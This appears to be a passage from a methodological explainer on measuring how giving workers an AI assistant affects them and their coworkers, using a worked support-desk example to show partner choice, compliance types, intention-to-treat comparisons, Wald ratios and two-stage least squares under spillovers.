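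In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 American knowledge workers to read short imagined workplace scenarios, with or without AI, and rate how far they would value, seek and act on a colleague's feedback. Across 2,444 ratings on a five-point scale, the intention to seek help was 0.24 points lower when the scenario involved doing the task with AI. The fall was 0.41 points for brainstorming and 0.26 for checking a piece of work. The differences for finding information and seeking reassurance were smaller and not statistically significant.

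If people act on these intentions, a partner who uses AI will interrupt the worker less. This gives the worker more time, which should raise their output. The worker may also hear less about what the partner is doing. The study did not measure either effect. Its participants already used AI at work at least a few times a week and did not distrust it, so more reluctant workers might respond differently.

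How a partner uses AI may affect both routes. In the scenarios with AI, the intention to seek help was about 0.31 points lower when the AI conversation was private than when it was in a workspace colleagues could see. A visible conversation also lets coworkers learn how to use the tool.

To estimate the spillover effect, researchers need to randomise AI access and measure coworkers' results. *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration* is a field experiment registered to run from July 2026 to February 2027. It will randomise both AI access and whether people work alone or in teams.

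### Choosing each worker's partner

The pair framework requires the analyst to name one partner for each worker, and the right choice depends on how one worker's access affects the other. For effects on output, a programmer's partner might be the person who reviews most of their code. For effects on take-up, it might be the colleague who sits nearby and shares tips. For effects through a bonus contest, it would be one of the worker's rivals in that contest.

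The analyst should choose partners from records made before the trial. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, for example, counted two engineers as reviewing peers if they had exchanged at least three code reviews in the 13 weeks before the rollout. A firm could count shared reviews, chats or shifts over a similar period. The analyst can then choose the set of pairs that together account for the most recorded contact, and exclude workers who have no close contact. Pairing everyone with their most frequent contact may not work, because Ana may work mostly with Ben while Ben works mostly with Chloe.

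Records made during the trial are an unsafe basis for identifying each worker's partners, because the tool can change who works with whom. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* reports a trial with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. After three months, employees with an AI assistant had become more central in the firm's collaboration and knowledge-sharing networks than employees without one. If an offer drew workers towards more productive colleagues and the analyst chose partners from these new contacts, workers with offers would have more productive partners than workers without, and the lottery would no longer make the two groups comparable. Fixing the list of pairs before the lottery prevents this, although an old list may miss people who have since changed teams.

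Choosing the wrong coworker usually makes the spillover look too small. Chao, Spiegelman and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation and inference for causal spillover effects in egocentric-network randomized trials*, derive the size of the error for trials in which some participants receive an intervention and pass on what they learn to their contacts. If the records match a share P of people to the right contact, then

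estimated spillover = P × true spillover

This holds for a difference in average outcomes when the matching errors are unrelated to how people would respond. At the support desk, the true effect of a partner's offer is to raise the average of agents without an offer by 0.5 tickets. Suppose half of all agents have offers, and the records name the right partner for 70% of the agents without one. For the other 30%, the recorded partner's offer is unrelated to the real partner's, so their average is 20.25 tickets whether or not the recorded partner has an offer.

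| Recorded partner | Right partner recorded (70%) | Wrong partner recorded (30%) | Average of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an offer | 20.5 | 20.25 | 20.425 |
| Has no offer | 20.0 | 20.25 | 20.075 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |

The estimate is 0.35 tickets, or 70% of the true figure. The average for agents in pairs where neither received an offer is also slightly too high, because some of their real partners have the assistant. Duflo and Saez expected their results to be similarly understated, since a university department does not always match the group of people who talk to each other.

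Chao and colleagues correct the error with a validation sample, a smaller group whose true contacts the researchers know. Before the lottery, a firm could ask some workers which coworker most affects their work. If 70% of their answers matched the records, the analyst would divide 0.35 by 0.7 and recover 0.5. The 70% is itself an estimate, which adds uncertainty, and workers may misjudge who affects them.

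Statisticians disagree about whether an uncorrected estimate is wrong. In *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference*, Xu and Forastiere (2026) want to measure the influence between people who really affect each other, and they treat any difference between the estimate and that influence as bias. They contrast this with work by Sävje, who regards the estimate as a valid answer to a narrower question. At the support desk, giving an offer to the coworker named in the records has an average effect of 0.35 tickets. That figure may be enough for a manager who will hand out licences using the same records, but it understates how much the real partners affect each other.

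An analyst who cannot decide which of two coworkers might affect a worker could record both coworkers' offers. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) explains that allowing for more sources of influence than really exist can leave the estimates unbiased but makes them less precise. Counting the worker's own offer, there are four combinations of offers with one coworker and eight with two. If 800 workers were spread evenly, each combination would contain 200 workers with one coworker recorded and 100 with two.

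## What comparisons by offer measure when coworkers affect each other

### Types of worker

A worker's type describes whether they would use the assistant under each of the four combinations of offers. Four yes-or-no answers give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible types. Some types seem implausible, such as using the assistant only if neither member of the pair has an offer.

Vazquez-Bare shortens the list by assuming that some combinations encourage use more than others, in the same order for everyone:

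D(1,1) ≥ D(1,0) ≥ D(0,1) ≥ D(0,0)

As before, the worker's own offer comes first. Under this form of monotonicity, a worker who would use the assistant when only the partner has an offer would also use it when only the worker has one, and when both do. Five types of worker satisfy this condition.

| Type | Uses it if both have offers | If only the worker does | If only the partner does | If neither does | Share at the support desk |
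|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-taker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0% |
| Social-interaction complier | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0% |
| Complier | Yes | Yes | No | No | 50% |
| Group complier | Yes | No | No | No | 10% |
| Never-taker | No | No | No | No | 40% |

One-sided noncompliance rules out the first two types, and the rates of use give the shares of the other three. Compliers, who use the assistant when only they have an offer, are 50% of workers. Group compliers, who use it only when both members of the pair have an offer, are another 10%. Never-takers are the remaining 40%.

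These are shares of individual workers, and Vazquez-Bare shows that the data are generally not enough to determine how types combine within pairs. Two never-takers would work together in 16% of pairs if partners' types were unrelated, and in as many as 40% if never-takers always worked with each other. The firm can measure this figure as the share of pairs with two offers in which nobody uses the assistant. But it cannot distinguish a pair of compliers from a complier working with a group complier, because in either pair both workers use the assistant when both have offers.

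### A worker who leaves the tool to the partner

One-sided noncompliance, where nobody without an offer can use the assistant, rules out 12 of the 16 types even without assuming monotonicity. The remaining four are compliers, group compliers, never-takers and a type we can call deferrers, who use the assistant when only they have an offer but leave it to their partner when both have one. In such a trial, assuming monotonicity therefore means assuming that there are no deferrers.

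That assumption is doubtful for some jobs. Suppose Ana and Ben write a weekly report together, and only one of them needs to run the draft through the assistant. Ana does it if she alone has access. If Ben also has access and is quicker with prompts, she leaves it to him.

The support desk could have such workers without the rates of use revealing them. Suppose that 45% of agents are compliers, 15% are group compliers, 5% are deferrers and 35% are never-takers. Use is then 45% + 5% = 50% when only the worker has an offer, and 45% + 15% = 60% when the coworker has one too. These rates match the example, so an analyst who assumed monotonicity would report 50% compliers, 10% group compliers and 40% never-takers, and each figure would be off by 5 percentage points.

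Vazquez-Bare describes monotonicity as untestable because each worker experiences only one of the four combinations, but averages can still contradict it. If workers with offers used the assistant less on average when their partners had offers too, some of them would have to be deferrers. The same reasoning applies within any group the firm defines before the lottery. For example, use might rise overall but fall among junior agents with senior partners. Even a rise in every group would not prove there are no deferrers.

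*Policy-relevant causal effect estimation using instrumental variables with interference* (Nibbering and Oosterveen, 2025) weakens the assumption by not requiring a worker's own offer to encourage use at least as much as the partner's does. This admits a sixth type, the peer complier, who uses the treatment if and only if the partner has an offer. The paper still assumes that a partner's offer never lowers a worker's use, so its framework excludes deferrers too.

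A deferrer who has the only offer in the pair uses the assistant, just as a complier does. Comparing workers who have the only offer in their pair with workers in pairs without offers therefore still shows the effect of access on people who would use the assistant if only they were offered it. Deferrers complicate comparisons that involve pairs with two offers, because the partner's offer stops them from using the assistant.

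### Three comparisons

With partners recorded, the firm can make three basic intention-to-treat (ITT) comparisons, each against pairs in which neither agent has an offer.

| Comparison | Who has an offer | Mean tickets | Difference from 20.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Only the worker | 21.5 | 1.5 |
| Spillover | Only the partner | 20.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | Both | 22.4 | 2.4 |

All three differences are causal effects of offers. The direct and spillover comparisons are also easy to interpret in this trial, because only one member of the pair can use the assistant. Each equals the effect of use, 3 tickets for the direct comparison and 1 for the spillover comparison, multiplied by the 50% take-up.

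The total comparison exceeds the sum of the other two by 0.4 tickets. Group compliers account for the difference, because they use the assistant only when both workers in their pair have offers. Their own use adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 tickets to the average, and their effect on their partners adds 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

Comparisons within pairs that already have one offer are harder to interpret. If the partner has an offer, giving the worker one too raises the worker's mean from 20.5 to 22.4, or by 1.9. The worker's own use accounts for 1.8 of this, and the other 0.1 arises because the worker's offer leads some partners to start using the assistant. If the worker already has an offer, giving the partner one raises the worker's mean from 21.5 to 22.4, or by 0.9. The partner's use contributes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and the remaining 0.3 comes from workers who start using the assistant themselves, so a third of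 the 0.9 is not a spillover effect.

### What happens when the analyst ignores partners

The usual analysis compares all workers with an offer to all workers without one. Its result depends on how the lottery distributes offers across pairs. Let p be the share of workers with an offer whose partner also has one, and q the share of workers without an offer whose partner has one. The two averages are

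Workers with an offer: (1 − p) × 21.5 + p × 22.4

Workers without an offer: (1 − q) × 20.0 + q × 20.5

Subtracting gives

ITT = 1.5 + 0.9 × p − 0.5 × q

The result is the direct comparison, plus part of the partner's influence on workers with offers, minus part of the partner's influence on workers without offers. Vazquez-Bare (2017) derived the general version of this formula for groups of any size in *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments*.

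To get the Wald ratio, the analyst divides by the share of workers with an offer who use the assistant, which is 0.5 + 0.1 × p. Three ordinary lotteries at the same desk, with the same assistant, give three different ratios.

| Lottery | p | q | ITT | Use among workers with an offer | Wald ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coin flip for each worker | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 55% | 3.09 |
| Exactly one offer per pair | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 2.0 |
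| Both members of a pair or neither | 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 60% | 4.0 |

#### Independent coin flips

When a separate coin flip decides each worker's offer, workers with and without an offer are equally likely to have a partner with one. Workers with an offer average 21.95 tickets and those without average 20.25, so the ITT is 1.7. The Wald ratio is 3.09, slightly above the true direct effect of 3.

The discrepancy arises because workers with an offer are more likely to have a partner who uses the assistant, even though partners' offers are balanced across the two groups. Among workers with an offer, half of the partners also have one and 60% of those use the assistant, so 30% of all partners use it. Among workers without an offer, half of the partners have one but only 50% of those use the assistant, so 25% of all partners use it. The 5-percentage-point difference in partner use adds 0.05 tickets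 to the ITT, which becomes 0.09 when divided by the take-up rate of 0.55.

Without group compliers, the ratio would be exact. Use would be 50% in pairs with two offers, the mean there would be 22.0, and the ITT would be 1.5. Owusu and Avila Márquez (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Causal Identification under Interference*. Suppose every worker has the same chance of an offer, offers are independent, and nobody's use depends on anyone else's offer. If the standard conditions, such as the exclusion restriction, also hold, the Wald ratio gives the average direct effect on compliers, even if workers affect each other's outcomes in ways the analyst cannot observe.

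But an average direct effect can conceal a lot. Vazquez-Bare's 2017 paper reanalyses a trial in Bogotá that paid families if their children attended school. A lottery assigned the payments child by child. In the 168 households with three registered children, attendance was only 0.6 percentage points higher among children with a payment than among those without one, and the difference was not statistically significant.

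Yet a payment raised a child's attendance by 16.4 points if no sibling had one. A child without a payment attended 14.6 points more if one sibling had a payment. For a child with a payment, one sibling's payment lowered attendance by 4.1 points. If one sibling had a payment, the child's own payment therefore changed attendance by 16.4 − 4.1 − 14.6 = −2.3 points. The plain difference was near zero because it averaged a large effect in families with no other payments and slightly negative effects in the other families.

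The 16.4-point estimate came from a small sample and had a standard error of 6.6. Still, the same pattern could occur at work if one licence were enough for two people, perhaps because the agent with the assistant forwards its best answers to a coworker. A firm that looked only at the plain difference might then cancel a useful tool.

#### One offer per pair

With exactly one offer per pair, every worker with an offer has a partner without one. The trial never observes a pair with two offers or none. Half of the agents with an offer use the assistant, so the two averages are

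Worker has the offer: 20 + 0.5 × direct effect = 20 + 0.5 × 3 = 21.5

Partner has the offer: 20 + 0.5 × spillover effect = 20 + 0.5 × 1 = 20.5

Subtraction removes the 20 and leaves 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1.0. Dividing by the 50% who use the assistant gives 3 − 1 = 2, the direct effect minus the spillover effect. The comparison understates the assistant's benefit because half the workers without an offer have a partner who uses it.

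If partners compete, the ratio overstates the direct effect instead. If one salesperson's use reduced the other's sales by 3 a week, the ratio would be 3 − (−3) = 6, twice the direct effect.

A larger sample would not help. Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, point out that in this design any effect of a person's own assignment could just as well be an effect of the partner's. At the support desk, a difference of 1.0 could mean that a worker's own offer adds 1.5 tickets and a partner's adds 0.5, or that a worker's own offer does nothing and a partner's reduces the worker's output by one ticket. Experimenters sometimes match similar people and treat one of each pair to make the groups more alike, but when the two people also work together, the comparison cannot separate these effects.

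Leaving some pairs without any offer solves the problem if the analyst uses those pairs as the comparison group. Vazquez-Bare illustrates this with an experiment by Foos and de Rooij on 5,190 two-voter households in Birmingham, England. In some households, the researchers randomly chose one person to receive a phone call encouraging them to vote in a 2012 local election, and about 45% of the people chosen took the call. An analysis that ignores effects on housemates suggests that the call raised turnout by 3.9 percentage points. Vazquez-Bare uses the households where nobody was chosen as the comparison group, and estimates that the call raised turnout by 6.8 points among people who took it and by 10.2 points among their housemates.

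The three figures fit together. When no pair has two offers, the Wald ratio that ignores partners equals

direct effect − q × spillover effect

The estimates imply that about 28% of the people not chosen lived with someone who was (q ≈ 0.28). The analysis that ignored housemates missed over 40% of the direct effect and all of the spillover.

#### Offers to whole pairs

If the lottery gives offers to both members of a pair or to neither, the Wald ratio is 2.4 / 0.6 = 4.0, the sum of the direct effect of 3 and the spillover effect of 1. Some of the gains counted as effects on users belong to never-takers, who resolve more tickets because their partners use the assistant.

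Kang and Keele (2018) prove in *Spillover Effects in Cluster Randomized Trials with Noncompliance* that the standard instrumental-variable analysis of trials like this one does not recover the usual effect on compliers when there are spillovers. They conclude that assigning whole groups is generally a poor way to learn about spillovers if some people decline the treatment, although an analyst can calculate a range of possible values under a monotonicity assumption. A firm that wants to know the effect of equipping everyone can still use the total comparison of 2.4, which this lottery estimates directly.

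### Fixed numbers of licences in larger teams

Firms often have a fixed number of licences, so they might offer access to exactly half of each team. This makes one worker's offer slightly informative about everyone else's. In a team of n, a worker with an offer has n/2 − 1 coworkers with offers, because the worker's own offer is one of the n/2. A worker without an offer has n/2. Each has n − 1 coworkers in total, so the difference between the two shares is

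(n/2 − 1) / (n − 1) − (n/2) / (n − 1) = −1 / (n − 1)

The difference is most extreme in a pair, where it is −1. Owusu and Avila Márquez give the same formula for any fixed number of offers, because an offer to one worker always leaves one fewer for the others.

| Team size | Coworkers with offers, if the worker has one | If the worker has none | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
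| 2 | 0% | 100% | −100 |
| 4 | 33.3% | 66.7% | −33.3 |
| 10 | 44.4% | 55.6% | −11.1 |
| 50 | 49.0% | 51.0% | −2.0 |

The resulting error in the ITT may or may not shrink as teams grow. Suppose the spillover depends on the share of coworkers with offers, and raising that share from none to all adds 0.5 tickets a week to a worker's output. The error is then 0.5 × (−1/9) ≈ −0.06 tickets a week in a team of 10 and about −0.01 in a team of 50.

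Now suppose that every coworker with an offer adds 0.5 tickets, perhaps because each one contributes new answers to a shared library. A worker with an offer has one fewer such coworker than a worker without an offer, so the error is −0.5 tickets in a team of any size. A larger team therefore reduces the error only if each coworker's influence shrinks as the team grows.

Deciding each worker's offer by a separate coin flip would remove the difference, but the number of licences used would vary. A single lottery for the whole firm nearly removes it while keeping the total fixed. If the firm draws 500 names from 1,000 without regard to team, each coworker's chance of an offer is 1/999 lower when a given worker gets one than when that worker doesn't.

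Owusu and Avila Márquez express the bias in a form that covers all of these designs. Each part of the bias is the product of how much people's outcomes respond to others' offers and how much others' offers differ between the groups being compared. If either factor is zero, that part of the bias disappears. The firm may have little control over the first factor, but it can influence the second through the design of the lottery.

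They also show how much the strength of the dependence matters, using a simulation based on a study of temporary-agency workers in Tuscany, where nobody randomised who took agency jobs. The true direct effect of an agency job was an 18 percentage point increase in the chance of a permanent contract. The average error was zero when workers took agency jobs independently, 1.2 points when whole postal areas took them together, and 15.8 points when a strong regional shock moved many workers at once. An AI rollout could have a similar problem if managers decided which departments got access and departments affected one another's results.

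### The dispute over intention-to-treat comparisons

Researchers disagree about how useful ITT comparisons are once people affect each other. Without spillovers, the ITT is the effect of use on compliers multiplied by the share of compliers. It therefore has the same sign as that effect and is never larger in size, and dividing it by take-up gives the effect itself. Vazquez-Bare argues that these properties make the ITT easy to interpret as a guide to policy, and that spillovers can eliminate all of them.

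When 60% of workers in pairs with two offers take up the tool, the total comparison equals 0.6 × (direct effect + spillover effect), assuming as before that the two effects add together.

| Direct effect | Spillover effect | Total comparison | Total comparison divided by take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows give the same result although the effects are reversed, and in the second row the ITT is more than twice the direct effect. The last row could describe two agents dividing a fixed number of calls, where the assistant changes what both do but the ITT is zero.

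The objection is strongest when workers without an offer can use the tool anyway. Vazquez-Bare shows that even the direct comparison can then average five different effects of use over different types of worker. He acknowledges that the objection is weaker in trials with one-sided noncompliance, where only workers with an offer can use the tool. In those trials, the direct comparison of 1.5 and the spillover comparison of 0.5 are still scaled-down versions of the effects of use.

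Defenders of the ITT reply that it is meant to measure the effect of an offer. *Connecting Instrumental Variable methods for causal inference to the Estimand Framework* (2020) treats it as equivalent to the "treatment policy" effect used in clinical trials, which is the effect of assignment regardless of the treatment people receive. Estimating this effect requires random assignment and complete outcome data, but no exclusion restriction.

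*Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials* (2019) warns that without that restriction, the ITT can differ from zero even when the treatment does nothing. This is a drawback for a drug researcher, but a firm buying licences may want its estimate to include such effects. For example, if a new panel on the screen slows down agents who never use the assistant, it will probably still slow them down after the purchase. Disappointment at losing the lottery, however, would disappear if everyone got a licence.

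The ITT can also include effects on coworkers. In *Causal Inference with Noncompliance and Unknown Interference*, Hoshino and Yanagi (2021) define a measure of how one person's offer changes the combined outcomes of the people around them, averaged over the possible offers to everyone else. The measure includes the effects of any changes in other people's use, so it suits a firm that wants to know a licence's total effect.

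At the support desk, the first licence in a pair adds 1.5 tickets a week for its holder and 0.5 for the partner, or 2.0 in total. The second adds 1.9 for its holder and 0.9 for the partner, or 2.8 in total. Suppose the firm has 100 pairs and 100 licences. Giving one licence to each pair would add 200 tickets a week, while giving licences to both workers in 50 pairs would add 240. The firm can calculate both totals without knowing who used the assistant.

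This defence holds only if the comparison matches the decision. A firm that plans to equip everyone needs the total comparison, which is 2.4 tickets per agent. The usual comparison gives 1.7 after independent coin flips, which is the average gain from a worker's own offer when half of the partners have one. With one offer per pair, it gives 1.0, which is what a worker gains when the offer goes to them instead of their partner. The last two figures are both causal effects of offers, but either would understate the gain from a full rollout.

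Nibbering and Oosterveen argue instead that policymakers need the effects of use, because these effects help them decide whether to concentrate a treatment in certain groups or spread it out. The licence calculation can answer that question without the effects of use only if take-up stays the same. This limitation is the coworker version of Athey and Imbens's concern about applying ITT results in new settings.

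Suppose the firm introduces training that persuades the 10% of agents who are group compliers to use the assistant whenever they have access. The first licence in a pair would then add 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 tickets for its holder and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the partner, or 2.4 in total. The second would add another 2.4, so the 100 licences would add 240 tickets however the firm distributed them, and equipping whole pairs would no longer be better. The ITT comparisons correctly describe what licences achieved without the training. To predict what they would achieve with it, the firm needs to know that an agent's own use adds 3 tickets and a partner's use adds 1.

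## Recovering the effects of use with instrumental variables

A manager who has only the support desk's table of averages can still recover the two effects behind it, 3 tickets a week from an agent's own use of the assistant and 1 from the partner's. The method is the Wald ratio from the single-worker case, applied once to each effect. Vazquez-Bare proves that it works for pairs under these conditions:

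- A lottery decides the offers, so neither worker's offer is related to how either of them would perform or whether either would use the tool.
- Offers affect results only through the two workers' use of the tool. This is the exclusion restriction.
- Nobody without an offer uses the tool (one-sided noncompliance).
- Workers in one pair do not affect workers in another.

The lottery doesn't have to give everyone the same odds. Suppose a busy office offers the tool to 80% of its workers and a quiet office to 20%. Pooling the offices would compare workers with offers, mostly from the busy office, to workers without offers, mostly from the quiet one. The analyst can instead average the results for each combination of offers within each office, then combine the offices' averages using the same office weights for every combination.

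The firm can check in its usage logs whether noncompliance is one-sided. Spillovers between pairs are harder to detect, but they do limited harm if they reach everyone equally. If good answers circulate around the whole desk and add 0.2 tickets to every agent's week, each average in the table rises by 0.2 and the differences between them stay the same. The estimates then describe a desk where other pairs already have the assistant, and they leave out the shared gain of 0.2 tickets.

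### The two ratios

Write Z′ and D′ for the partner's offer and use. In pairs without offers nobody uses the assistant, so the average result is the average without AI:

E[Y | Z = 0, Z′ = 0] = E[Y(0,0)]

Now take the workers who have the only offer in their pair. Their partners cannot use the assistant, so a worker's result is Y(1,0) if the worker uses it and Y(0,0) if not. Since D(1,0) is 1 for workers who would use it in this position and 0 for the rest, one line covers both cases:

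Y = Y(0,0) + D(1,0) × [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]

This step relies on the exclusion restriction, because it gives a worker who declined an offer the same result that the worker would have had without one. Workers who decline add nothing to the last term, so averaging gives

E[Y | Z = 1, Z′ = 0] = E[Y(0,0)] + c × E[Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | D(1,0) = 1]

where c is the share of these workers who use the assistant. The lottery makes E[Y(0,0)] the same here as in pairs without offers. Subtracting it and dividing by c, which the logs show, leaves the direct effect:

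Direct effect = (E[Y | Z = 1, Z′ = 0] − E[Y | Z = 0, Z′ = 0]) / E[D | Z = 1, Z′ = 0]

At the support desk this is (21.5 − 20.0) / 0.5 = 3.

The spillover effect comes from the other members of the same pairs, who have no offer themselves but whose partners do. They cannot use the assistant, so their results change only if the partner uses it:

Y = Y(0,0) + D′ × [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]

The same averaging and subtraction give

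Spillover effect = (E[Y | Z = 0, Z′ = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0, Z′ = 0]) / E[D′ | Z = 0, Z′ = 1]

The denominator is now the partner's rate of use. At the support desk the ratio is (20.5 − 20.0) / 0.5 = 1.

Neither ratio uses data from pairs with two offers, so a firm could estimate both effects from a trial in which some pairs receive one offer and the rest receive none.

### Whose effects these are

The direct ratio gives the average effect of compliers' own use when their partners are not using the assistant. The spillover ratio gives the average effect of a partner's use on workers who are not using the assistant and whose partners are compliers. These workers may be compliers, group compliers or never-takers, since none of them can use the assistant without an offer.

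The two averages cover different people, so comparing them does not show whether own use or a partner's use matters more to any given worker. Suppose that at another desk the direct ratio is 3.0 and the spillover ratio is 3.4. Half of the workers with complier partners are compliers themselves and gain 2.0 tickets from the partner's use, while the other half gain 4.8, which averages to 3.4. Compliers gain an average of 3.0 tickets from their own use, more than the 2.0 they gain from their partners' use, even though the spillover ratio is larger.

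Adding the ratios can also mislead. In the support-desk example, the sum of 3 and 1 equals each agent's gain when both use the assistant, but only because the example assumes that effects are the same for everyone and add together. Suppose instead that one user per pair is enough, because that agent forwards every good answer. Each agent then gains 3 tickets whether one or both use the assistant, but the ratios are 3 and 3, which add up to 6.

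The trial can also show how compliers differ from other workers without AI. Suppose agents who decline the only offer in their pair average 18 tickets. If they make up half of all agents and the overall average without AI is 20, compliers must average 22 without it. Vazquez-Bare applies the same calculation to partners. If agents whose partners declined the only offer average 19.5 tickets, agents with complier partners would average 20.5 without AI. The spillover estimate would then come from agents who handle slightly more tickets than average even without AI, so the firm should be cautious about applying it to the rest.

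The firm can also describe these groups using records of tenure or past ratings. Everyone who uses the assistant while holding the only offer in their pair is a complier, so the firm can look up those workers' records directly.

### Workers who defer to a partner

The ratios do not require the full monotonicity ordering that reduced 16 types of worker to five, because the derivation uses only what workers do when they have the only offer or no offer. It does not use D(1,1), which is what they would do if both members had offers.

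Kormos, Lieli and Huber (2025) prove this in *Interacting Treatments With Endogenous Takeup* for trials that include deferrers, who don't take the treatment when their partner is also offered it. They call these people cross-defiers, and needed the category to interpret a trial at a Canadian college. The trial offered first-year students tutoring, financial incentives, both or neither, so each student was in effect both members of a pair.

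When some agents are deferrers, the direct ratio averages their gains with those of compliers. In the earlier example with 45% compliers and 5% deferrers, half of the agents with the only offer still use the assistant, and a tenth of those users are deferrers. If compliers gain 3.2 tickets and deferrers gain 1.2, the ratio is 0.9 × 3.2 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 3.0. This is the correct average for agents who would use the assistant if they alone were offered it. After a full rollout, the deferrers would stop using the assistant, so the ratio would understate the 3.2 tickets that compliers gain. The average gain among all users would also depend on the group compliers who would start using the assistant, and the ratio does not measure their gains.

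Comparing workers whose partners all have offers is less reliable. At the support desk, the 1.9-ticket gain from such a worker's offer includes 0.1 from partners who start using the assistant, so the ratio is 1.9 / 0.6 = 3.17 instead of 3. Kormos and colleagues show that this ratio can also give some effects a negative weight when there are deferrers.

### When an offer acts without use

The exclusion restriction is the condition most likely to fail in a workplace, because colleagues and managers can react to a licence that its holder never uses. If the offer changes average results by s tickets in some way other than use, the instrumental-variables estimate is off by s divided by take-up, which is twice s at 50% take-up and ten times s at 10%.

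The table shows what three common reactions would do at the support desk, where the true effects are still 3 and 1. Resentment has two rows because its consequences depend on who feels it.

| Reaction to the offer | Mean, no offers | Mean, own offer only | Mean, partner's offer only | Direct ratio | Spillover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 21.5 | 20.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Training adds 0.4 tickets for everyone offered | 20.0 | 21.9 | 20.5 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
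| Managers move 1 ticket to the licence holder from the partner | 20.0 | 22.5 | 19.5 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Resentment costs 0.3 tickets when only the partner is offered | 20.0 | 21.5 | 20.2 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Resentment costs 0.3 tickets for everyone refused | 19.7 | 21.5 | 20.2 | 3.6 | 1.0 |

#### Training for licence holders only

A firm that hands out licences may also train the people who receive them. If the training includes general advice on answering customers, agents who never open the assistant will improve as well, and the ratio will wrongly include their improvement in the estimated effect on users. Training that only leads people to use the assistant more readily or more skilfully does not violate the exclusion restriction, but the ratio then estimates the effect of use by trained workers.

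The remedy is to give everyone the general training before the lottery and limit the licence holders' session to operating the tool. However, the training may prompt workers without licences to try AI tools elsewhere. To measure the effect of the training itself, a firm can assign it in a separate lottery, so that some workers receive only the training, some only the licence, some both and some neither.

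#### Managers who move work

A manager who sees that Ana has a licence and Ben does not may send Ana more tickets, whether or not she uses the assistant. Moving one ticket a week from Ben to Ana raises her count and lowers his by the same amount, which makes a helpful spillover of 1 look like a loss of 1.

The firm can prevent this by having software assign tickets without regard to who has a licence, and by hiding the list of licence holders from whoever sets the workload. It should also record how many tickets each agent receives, and their difficulty if possible, to check that assignment did not depend on licences.

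If Ana receives more tickets because the assistant has made her faster, however, the extra work results from her use, so the exclusion restriction still holds. Ben's smaller workload is then part of the spillover effect. Fixed ticket assignment also removes this response, so the trial measures the assistant's effect under fixed workloads. A firm that expects managers to adjust workloads after a full rollout may prefer to let the software assign tickets according to each agent's speed, as long as assignment doesn't depend directly on who holds a licence.

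#### Resentment among those refused

An agent who sees a partner receive a licence may be annoyed and put in less effort, which lowers the spillover ratio. If agents in pairs without offers are just as annoyed, the comparison group's performance falls too. The spillover ratio is then correct, but the direct ratio is too high.

A phased rollout reduces the problem. The firm promises everyone access by a stated date and uses the lottery only to decide who gets it first. Workers may then postpone tasks the tool could help with until they have access, so this approach suits jobs such as answering customers, where work cannot wait for weeks.

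The firm could also announce the lottery results two weeks before any licence becomes active. Nobody could use the assistant during those weeks, so any difference in outcomes between the groups beyond chance must come from the offer itself. The firm could then detect an early change in workloads or morale, but not a reaction that begins only once people see the tool in use.

### One regression for both effects

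Analysts usually estimate the two effects together with two-stage least squares (2SLS). The regression explains a worker's result by the worker's use, the partner's use and the product of the two, which equals 1 only if both use the assistant:

Y = b₀ + b₁ × D + b₂ × D′ + b₃ × D × D′ + error

The instruments are the matching offers Z, Z′ and Z × Z′. In the first stage, the method predicts each of the three use variables from the offers. In the second, it regresses results on those predictions instead of on actual use, so that workers' choices about whether to use the tool don't bias the estimates.

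There are four combinations of offers and four coefficients, so the regression is *saturated*, meaning that its predictions equal the average rates of use in each combination. At the support desk, if the two members' types are unrelated, both agents use the assistant in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs with two offers.

| Own offer, partner's offer | Predicted own use | Predicted partner's use | Predicted use by both | Mean tickets |
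|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| (1,0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 21.5 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 20.5 |
| (1,1) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 22.4 |

The first row gives b₀ = 20. The (1,0) row then gives 20 + 0.5 × b₁ = 21.5, so b₁ = 3, and the (0,1) row gives 20 + 0.5 × b₂ = 20.5, so b₂ = 1. These are the same calculations as the two Wald ratios. Vazquez-Bare proves that the estimates and their standard errors are identical in any such trial with one-sided noncompliance.

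Only the last row contains b₃, so anything specific to pairs with two offers affects the estimate of b₃ and leaves the other estimates unchanged. Suppose agents get in each other's way when both use the assistant, and each loses 1 ticket. The mean in the last row falls to 22.4 − 0.36 = 22.04. The full regression still gives 3 and 1, but if the analyst leaves out both products and the trial has equal numbers of agents in the four rows, the estimates become 2.7 and 0.7. The analyst should drop the products only when no pair has two offers, because they are then zero for everyone.

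### Why the product's coefficient misleads

The coefficient b₃ can include more than the interaction between the two workers' use, which is the extra gain or loss when both use the assistant and the figure a firm would like to know when deciding whether to give licences to whole pairs. The pairs in which both members use the assistant include group compliers, who appear in neither Wald ratio. If they gain more or less than compliers, the difference ends up in b₃.

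Write g for the share of workers who are group compliers and m for the share of pairs with two offers in which both members use the assistant. Under the monotonicity ordering, Vazquez-Bare's formula is

b₃ = interaction + (g / m) × (direct effect on group compliers − direct effect on compliers) + (g / m) × (spillover from group compliers − spillover from compliers)

At the support desk, g = 0.1 and m = 0.36. Suppose there is no interaction and every partner's use adds 1 ticket, but group compliers gain only 1.2 tickets from their own use, against 3 for compliers. Then

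b₃ = (0.1 / 0.36) × (1.2 − 3) = −0.5

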